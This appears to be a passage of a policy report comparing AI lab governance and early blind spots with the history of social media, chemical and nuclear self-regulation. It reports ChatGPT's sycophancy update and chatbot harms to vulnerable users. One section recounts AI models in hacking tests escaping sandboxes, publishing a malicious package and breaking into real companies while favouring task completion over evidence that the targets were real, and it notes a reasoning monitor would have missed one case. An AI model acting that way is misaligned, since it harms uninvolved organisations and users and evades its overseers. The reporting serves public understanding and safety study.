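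The founders' share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google, which are both investors and suppliers, hold shares that generally carry no votes.

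Employees will get shares with votes on a few matters, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as tie-breakers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the power to override the trustees will belong largely to the managers and staff whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

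Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, but the four trustees Lichtenberg lists are a health charity's chief executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be good at choosing directors, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

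This is how power is divided at the four companies, assuming that Anthropic's listing goes ahead as planned:

| Company | Elects and removes directors | Can change the charter | Can sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board and Zuckerberg | Nobody |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, Page and Brin | Nobody |
| OpenAI | The Foundation; other shareholders can remove up to a third of directors a year with a two-thirds vote | The board and shareholders, but the Foundation can veto a change of public purpose | State attorneys general; large shareholders |
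| Anthropic | The trust for a majority; the founders for the rest | The board and the founders, but the trust can protect its own right to elect directors | Large shareholders |

Shareholders of any of these companies can sue directors for harming the company, but Meta and Alphabet have no legal duty to pursue a mission. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not members of the public, sue over a benefit corporation's neglect of its purpose. If the company is listed, the shareholders suing must own at least 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Fried and Reiter contradict themselves on whether Anthropic's trust can veto a change to the company's public purpose.

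### A board that wants to delay

Suppose each company has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars. Safety tests suggest it could help attackers, and most directors want to wait six months, but the chief executive wants to release it now.

At Meta the chief executive is Zuckerberg, who could replace the directors who disagreed with him. Elon Musk has similar power over xAI.

At Alphabet, Page and Brin could replace the directors if they voted together. If Google DeepMind's leaders wanted a delay, they would have to persuade Google's chief executive, because the lab has no independent board that could order one.

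At OpenAI, no investor could force the release. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but most of them also sit on its own board. The Foundation's safety committee could also order the delay even if the company's board wanted to go ahead. The other shareholders could remove a third of the directors, but that would do little to end the delay, since the remaining directors could keep it in place.

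Anthropic's trust could not order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the filing gives it no say over strategy or daily management. But the four directors the trust elects could outvote the other three if they agreed and every seat was full. With a vacancy, the board could split evenly and leave Amodei to decide. The founders could not remove the trust's directors with their share, though Mowshowitz says the founders could still win with the employees' support.

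OpenAI's safety committee is, on paper, the strongest protection at any of the four companies. But OpenAI's directors had even more power in 2023, and when they fired Sam Altman, he was reinstated within a week. Charters don't cover what happens when most of the staff threaten to leave, and a lab does not make anyone safer by losing its researchers to a rival.

### Do these structures make a difference?

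Defenders of the two labs can fairly say that no large internet company gave up this much control. Facebook's closest attempt was its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and can overrule the company on individual posts but cannot elect directors or stop a product. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's benefit status "a bigger deal" than Google's "Don't be evil" and says the status could lead some investors to discount the shares. Anthropic's founders have also each promised to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which weakens their reasons to put profit first.

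These are real differences in legal power, but there is little evidence that anyone has used that power. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement has not been tested. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said that its Foundation or trust had ordered this autumn's pauses.

There is more evidence that the need for capital weakens these structures. OpenAI created its profit cap in 2019 to attract investors and abolished it six years later to attract more. DeepMind needed Google's money too much to bargain for independence. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments for computing power, so a long delay would cost it far more now than in 2023. Founder control survives more easily, perhaps because investors expect founders to want growth too. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025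 had more than one class of shares.

Other labs have not copied the governance structures of OpenAI and Anthropic. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and started their own companies, neither set up anything like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Fried and Reiter argue that such bodies do little good if only one or two firms have them, because of the same free-rider problem that weakened the labs' promises to pause.

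The need for money did not always decide the outcome. OpenAI kept its non-profit in control in 2025 even though SoftBank's deadline gave it a strong reason not to. Two state attorneys general could insist on this because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no public official has the same power over its trust.

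## Which blind spots have appeared in AI labs, and did the internet's history point to them?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control of the company, but this did not prevent the release because managers thought the update was an improvement. Since then, OpenAI has faced lawsuits over harm to vulnerable users and put advertising into ChatGPT, and several labs have found that their models broke into real organisations during tests. The internet's history is a useful guide to such problems only if a reader could have used it to identify them before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

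### ChatGPT's flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using a mixture of "reward signals" for accuracy, safety, and whether users like the answer, among other things. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this change and several others each looked useful on their own, but together weakened the main signal that had been holding back sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The updated model praised users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

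The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no launch test for it, so these staff had only their impressions to weigh against the good test results. The company released the update and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

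Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, place more weight on return visits than OpenAI does. The two *New York Times* reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the winning version. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had hired a firm to track usage in early 2023, and he recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used the product. By 2025, how often users returned had become an important measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going, but was overruled.

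Facebook's staff had lost a similar argument about the feed, but OpenAI reversed its decision within days and published a detailed explanation, which Facebook had not done. Users pushed OpenAI to act by complaining as soon as they got the update. One showed ChatGPT saying that a café serving soggy cereal had potential.

OpenAI only partly fixed the problem. It went back to its March version, which Altman admitted was also too sycophantic, because an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have tested for it earlier.

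OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but a count of return visits can't show whether a user is satisfied or dependent. In October 2025 Turley told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

### Vulnerable and young users

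OpenAI's staff had worried about dependence since 2020, when an app called Replika was using the company's technology to offer artificial friends, and some users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. Others at the company argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

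In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. As with Instagram, the correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it gave OpenAI a reason to investigate further. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

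People outside OpenAI supplied much of the evidence. In March 2025 strangers began e-mailing Altman to say that ChatGPT had revealed the mysteries of the universe to them in wonderful conversations, and he asked colleagues to look into it. The *Times* later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattery update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The complaint, as described by the family's law firm (Edelson, 2026), alleges that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Launch tests with only short exchanges would be poorly suited to finding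 that weakness.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 per cent of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If one user in a thousand is in crisis and a detector is right 99 per cent of the time, then among a million users it would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag 9,990, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. It would also miss people who only hint at their distress. Even perfect figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's crisis, since people in trouble may turn to it for help.

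The same publication describes an update to GPT-5, the model that had replaced the one in the Raine case. In tests chosen by OpenAI, clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer inadequate answers from the updated model than from the older one, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 safer, but said it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

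The courts have not yet settled who is responsible. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. In December the families still did not know whether the law can hold the company liable, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). Edelson also describes lawsuits over a shooting, which allege that OpenAI did nothing when the attacker opened a second account and continued the same conversations. The company has acknowledged that it didn't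 alert the police, and Altman apologised.

Safeguards for teenagers have improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a system that automatically moves anyone estimated to be under 18 to a stricter version. That version is meant not to use romantic language, encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings. These protections are on by default, unlike Instagram's early ones. The parental controls are weaker, because both parent and child must opt in, and OpenAI estimates ages without verifying them, as Fortune (2026) notes.

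Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, note that OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta took twelve years after buying Instagram. They suggest that scrutiny of social media may have led AI companies to act sooner. If so, the internet's history has already helped these companies address this blind spot earlier. But not all the remedies used for social media suit chatbots. In a Pew survey, 64 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots, most often to look things up or get help with schoolwork, and about 12 per cent had sought emotional support. A two-hour daily limit like Instagram's would also restrict their use for schoolwork.

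Safety changes can distress people who have become attached to a chatbot. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 adults who used AI companions regularly. Some had received sexual content they hadn't asked for, while others felt stigmatised by safety features. The researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about AI companions, so they are unlikely to be typical. But they are right that a company can alter or remove a companion overnight. When users objected that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor, OpenAI let them choose a friendlier personality.

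### Advertising in ChatGPT

At a Harvard event in May 2024, Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and said that combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026 the company announced it would test adverts on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription in the United States. It promised that adverts wouldn't influence answers, that advertisers wouldn't see conversations, and that it wouldn't show adverts to under-18s or next to sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. By November, according to Belli, some tiers of users were seeing adverts.

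Altman hadn't promised never to sell advertising, and adverts help to pay for a service that many people couldn't otherwise afford. This also isn't quite a blind spot, since Altman had described the danger himself. The change matters more as evidence of how financial pressure can weaken a company's reservations. Google made a similar change much faster. In 1998 its founders wrote in an academic paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", and Google began selling search adverts two years later.

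Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the plan in February 2026 and wrote in the *New York Times* that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She expected the first adverts to follow the rules, but thought advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override them later.

Belli worries about how much chatbots learn about their users. A social media company might guess that someone who looks at pictures of dogs owns one, whereas people tell chatbots directly about their illnesses and secrets. Outsiders would also struggle to notice if adverts began to affect the answers. Researchers can collect public posts to see what a feed promotes, but only the user and the company see a private conversation, so an auditor would need users to donate their conversations. Hitzig and Belli are both making forecasts, and later critics can check whether OpenAI has followed its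 own rules.

### Models that broke into real systems

AI labs test how well their models can hack so they know how dangerous a release might be. One common exercise is capture the flag, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from attacking anything.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a test agent had escaped from its enclosed environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ross McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

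All four happened in exercises built by an outside contractor. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped once it recognised its surroundings were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

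Anthropic first attributed the mistake mostly to the set-up and said the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task, and had been reckless about the possible harm.

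Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed misbehaviour this serious. None had mixed signs of simulation and reality in an exercise with no permitted solution. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case too, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic had described milder versions of both faults in earlier safety reports, so it knew about them but underestimated how serious they could become.

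Anthropic has since added tests and monitoring, set conditions for contractors, and given the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation. In a re-creation of the PyPI episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models always correctly identified the environment as simulated first, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

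Other labs had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies' systems. Misconfigured internet access can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions during the test.

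Anthropic argues that ordinary users are unlikely to see such behaviour, because they don't tell models to carry out cyberattacks and the released versions have safeguards. It also found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done. That eases concern about malice, but the organisations the models broke into had never agreed to take part in a test.

### What a reader could have named in 2022

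In the table below, a case counts as foretold if the internet's history already included both the same cause and the same kind of harm, and as partly foretold if an important part of either was new.

| Case | Already in the internet record | New with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Facebook tuned its feed to users' reactions, and warnings lost to usage figures | The company's own model gives the flattery | Foretold |
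| Vulnerable users | Instagram's research on teenagers; protections that were late and optional | A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions or despair | Partly foretold |
| Advertising | Google's founders distrusted search adverts, then depended on them | People confide in the product directly | Foretold, with the harm still unproven |
| Break-ins during tests | No close equivalent | A model ignores evidence that its target is real | Not foretold |

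In each of the first three cases, a company gains when people come back and has trouble measuring what happens to them. Engagement tuning explains the flattery best. It explains only part of the harm to vulnerable users, because Instagram showed teenagers other people's posts, while ChatGPT writes the replies itself.

The nearest precedent for the break-ins is probably the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that spread across the early internet much faster than its author intended. But it followed simple instructions and didn't have to judge whether its surroundings were real. AI researchers had come much closer to describing the danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues, discussed systems that cause damage while pursuing a harmless goal, and the difficulty of letting them explore safely. Anyone worried about this danger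 in 2022 would have learned more from the labs' own research than from the history of Facebook.

Hindsight makes all these matches look better than they are, and how well they fit depends on how broadly someone describes each case. "The company's tests missed the harm" fits all four, but it would also fit most industrial accidents. "Thumbs-up buttons will make a chatbot flatter people" fits one case exactly, but nobody could have predicted it directly from the platforms' history. The verdicts would be less generous if a case had to match in every detail.

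Warnings written beforehand are better evidence, and several of the most exact came from people studying AI. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Krueger's concerns came from testing a chatbot. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* compared chatbots with social media in March 2025, a month before the flattery update, and asked whether AI companies would learn from social networks' mistakes. AI research described the fault more precisely, but the history of social networks gave a better idea of why a company might release the product anyway.

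The same history also led to a prominent alarm that was false, or at least premature. After disputes over Facebook's part in the 2016 American election, many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the elections of 2024. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Incidents did occur, including a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

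Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only some of what circulates. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and reached a similar view. About half involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

The warnings may have helped to prevent the harm they described. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the 2024 vote. Today's models are far more capable, so the fact that AI did little apparent harm in the 2024 elections doesn't settle what will happen in later ones. Still, someone using the internet's history to predict AI's dangers in 2022 would probably have put elections near the top of the list, and might not have thought of flattery at all.

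## How far can the history of one industry predict another's?

The internet's history was partly useful for predicting AI's first blind spots, but with only two industries to compare, the correct predictions could be luck. Sceptics point out that most new technologies had utopian promoters, that profit alone could explain the platforms' failures, and that AI differs from the early internet in important ways.

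### Every technology had its utopians

The media scholar Vincent Mosco argued in *The digital sublime* (2004) that people tell much the same myths about each new communication technology and forget the ones they told about the last. His earlier conference paper, *From Here to Banality* (2002), collected many examples. A British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph for "removing causes of misunderstanding, and promoting peace and harmony throughout the world". In 1880 a single electric arc lamp in a shop window could draw a crowd. In the 1920s *The New Republic* praised radio because it had "found a way to dispense with political middlemen". By 1930 the magazine had decided that American radio was going to waste.

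A trait that all technologies share cannot predict which ones will go wrong. For example, suppose that eight of 20 new technologies caused a serious harm that their makers should have foreseen. Someone who knows only this should put the chance of such a harm from the next technology at 8 in 20, or 40 per cent.

| Trait | Among the 8 that went wrong | Among the 12 that did not | Chance of harm, given the trait |
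|---|---|---|---|
| Had utopian promoters | 8 | 12 | 8 in 20 (40%) |
| Makers judged success by usage | 7 | 3 | 7 in 10 (70%) |

Learning that AI has utopian promoters leaves the estimate at 40 per cent, but learning that its makers judge success by usage raises it to 70 per cent. The difference comes from each trait's likelihood ratio, which is the share of failures with the trait divided by the share of successes with it. The ratio is 1 for utopian promoters (8/8 divided by 12/12) and 3.5 for judging success by usage (7/8 divided by 3/12). Multiplying the original odds of 8 to 12 by 3.5 gives 28 to 12, or 70 per cent.

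Nobody has real figures like these. Mosco chose technologies that were famous for exciting people, so his examples can't show that every technology had its utopians. But they show that utopianism is common enough to be a poor predictor.

A trait common to many industries can contribute to harm without predicting which industries will cause it. Mosco thought that myths about the internet had encouraged governments to deregulate telecommunications, and he blamed that policy for some of the false accounting and company failures of the early 2000s. But utopian talk doesn't always discourage regulation. Congress created a federal licensing commission in 1927 despite the hopes for radio, whereas in 1997 the White House told officials to let the internet industry lead. Officials respond differently to promoters' claims from one technology to the next, so their responses should predict harm better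 than the claims do.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a useful comparison because it promised to police itself for openly defensive reasons. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 its main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to adopt.

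Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. It told companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't say by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, nobody checked their reports, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. American factories have to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

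Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as were large and well-known ones. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time, but that method gave little information about companies that were members throughout. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped. Total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the industry could have cited a large improvement that had little to do with its programme.

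Later research is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership prevented accidents. It estimated the reduction at about three accidents a year for every 100 plants using one method, and about two-thirds of an accident using another. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people, so members may have tried hardest where safety also saved them money. Similarly, AI companies did best on the voluntary commitments that suited them.

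The association later required outside auditors to certify its members. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the reforms seemed to have helped. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khaneha, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. This is a bad sign for the White House Accord, which relies heavily on auditors hired by the AI companies.

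The chemical industry's record weakens the idea that utopianism caused the internet industry to fail at self-regulation. Chemical companies, which had no utopian like Barlow behind them, also joined a programme, enjoyed the reputation it gave them and left the expensive work undone. But their record strengthens a more general prediction, that self-regulation will fail when nobody can punish a company for ignoring the rules. The privacy programmes of the 1990s are another example.

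### Why nuclear plants inspect each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known example of an industry policing itself successfully. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They realised that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. The title of the main history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes this shared risk.

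About every two years, a team of INPO staff and specialists from other companies inspects each plant and reports in person to its owner's chief executive. INPO also shows the chief executives a ranking of their companies at an annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO's rating affects what a company pays for insurance. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some owners to shut plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed safety problems.

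In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output, and by 2010 it produced 91 per cent. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to none. INPO's own president presented these figures, but the head of the government's regulator also gives INPO credit. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

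INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the Commission, which also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. INPO has also missed serious problems. The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum (2008) pointed out its standards are higher than the Commission's, so any plant that breaks the Commission's rules has already fallen below INPO's. Plants such as Davis-Besse in Ohio nevertheless deteriorated until they had to close for more than a year.

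King and Lenox suggest that INPO did better than Responsible Care partly because it had fewer members and government regulation limited competition between them. They also point to INPO's power to report a stubborn company to the Commission. INPO did this twice, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Aashish Reddy adds that an American law makes every operator pay towards the cost of a major accident at anyone's plant, which gives each company a financial reason to care about other companies' safety.

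Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that AI companies learn from the nuclear and aviation industries. AI labs lack several of the conditions that helped INPO:

| | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | AI labs, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 130 to 160 companies, with many more outside | Every US company with a nuclear plant | Six companies in the White House Accord |
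| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and experts from rival plants | Auditors that each company hires |
| What happens to a company that fails | Nothing, in practice | Higher insurance costs, pressure to shut down, the regulator | No penalty under the Accord |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited | Intense |

INPO is having trouble with newcomers that more closely resemble the AI industry. Camacho reports that the US government chose nine companies, some of them from Silicon Valley, for a pilot programme for new reactors, and that only one has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hopes to join. One former Commission official said that new companies question any expense that does not directly help them make money.

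### What is different about AI

In 1996 almost anyone could afford to start a website, whereas training a leading AI model requires a vast amount of computing power. Regulators therefore have only a few companies to watch, and can also track the specialised chips they buy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control chips as governments control uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. This approach also fails once a company releases a model's weights, since anyone can copy them. Another drawback is that high costs make companies more dependent on investors.

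The American government paid for the early internet and then left its commercial development to industry. It is much more involved with AI companies, which sell to the armed forces and give officials early access to new models. But a government that wants AI for military use, or wants to stay ahead of China, has its own reasons to speed up development. The Pentagon wanted looser limits on military use than Anthropic did, and it punished the company for refusing some uses. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI responded by urging their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

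Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in his 2024 essay "Generative AI Is Doomed" that regulators would show less restraint than they had in the 1990s, because legislators had since become angry with large technology companies, films had taught the public to fear intelligent machines, and some AI developers were inviting regulation. He thought this was bad because he expected a flood of laws that would cripple the technology.

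He was partly right about the laws, since the EU and several American states have passed them. But they have not crippled AI, and Congress has not passed one for the most advanced models. Politicians can recognize a technology's dangers and still disagree about what to do, or care more about its benefits.

The early internet also had nothing like "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter AI researchers published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced AI, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI itself supported the letter in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said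 afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

But the letter asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Companies could support this request without giving up any revenue, so the letter is weak evidence that the signatories' employers would accept a costly rule.

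### Do companies that ask for rules want them?

Social media companies asked for rules too. In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in the *Washington Post* that the internet needed new regulation on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Facebook spent about $17 million on federal lobbying that year and nearly $20 million the next. It also helped fund American Edge, a group that campaigned against bills to limit the power of the largest technology companies. A company may lobby for a law it has publicly supported, so lobbying isn't always a sign of bad faith. But Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law, so Zuckerberg's request for one has had little effect on his company.

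OpenAI's record has a similar gap. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The next month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, saying such rules should come from the federal government. A year later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind as competition from China grew, but the agency he proposed in 2023 would have needed much the same power.

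AI companies have also begun to spend heavily on politics. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than ten times as much as in 2023, while Meta spent about $26 million. Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates friendly to the industry, raised about $125 million that year. Its largest backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on AI safety.

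Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. No large social media company is known to have done anything comparable. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, though that law mostly required things the company was already doing.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law was less strict than its public position suggested. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It did not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had earlier fought a federal ban on such laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws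 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

Going to court would protect companies from arbitrary bans, which is a reasonable aim. But officials would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before anyone had used the model. Even the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing, might not have met that standard.

General calls for regulation, whether from AI labs or Facebook, are therefore weak evidence of what the companies will accept. Their positions on particular bills are better evidence, especially when a bill would go against their interests. Judging by those positions, Anthropic has supported regulation more than its rivals have, but it has still tried to limit a regulator's power over it.

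### Choosing an analogy

Scholars who compare AI with other technologies usually look for a partial match. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the best comparison depends on the kind of AI. If a system could cause widespread harm, is expensive to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments might control it through international institutions like those for nuclear technology. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.

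Vermeer recommends the internet as a model only for AI that poses minimal risks. The internet could still serve as a warning about riskier AI, because a comparison can identify policies to avoid as well as policies to copy.

Verity Harding, who used to lead policy at DeepMind, looked mainly for examples to copy in *AI Needs You* (2024). She chose the space race, the internet and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby in 1978. IVF is probably her best case. After a long public debate, Britain allowed research on human embryos under licence but banned it beyond 14 days after fertilisation. The limit was exact, and an inspector could check whether scientists had kept to it. She also praises the international co-operation behind the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and the patient committee work that kept the internet's system of names and addresses open.

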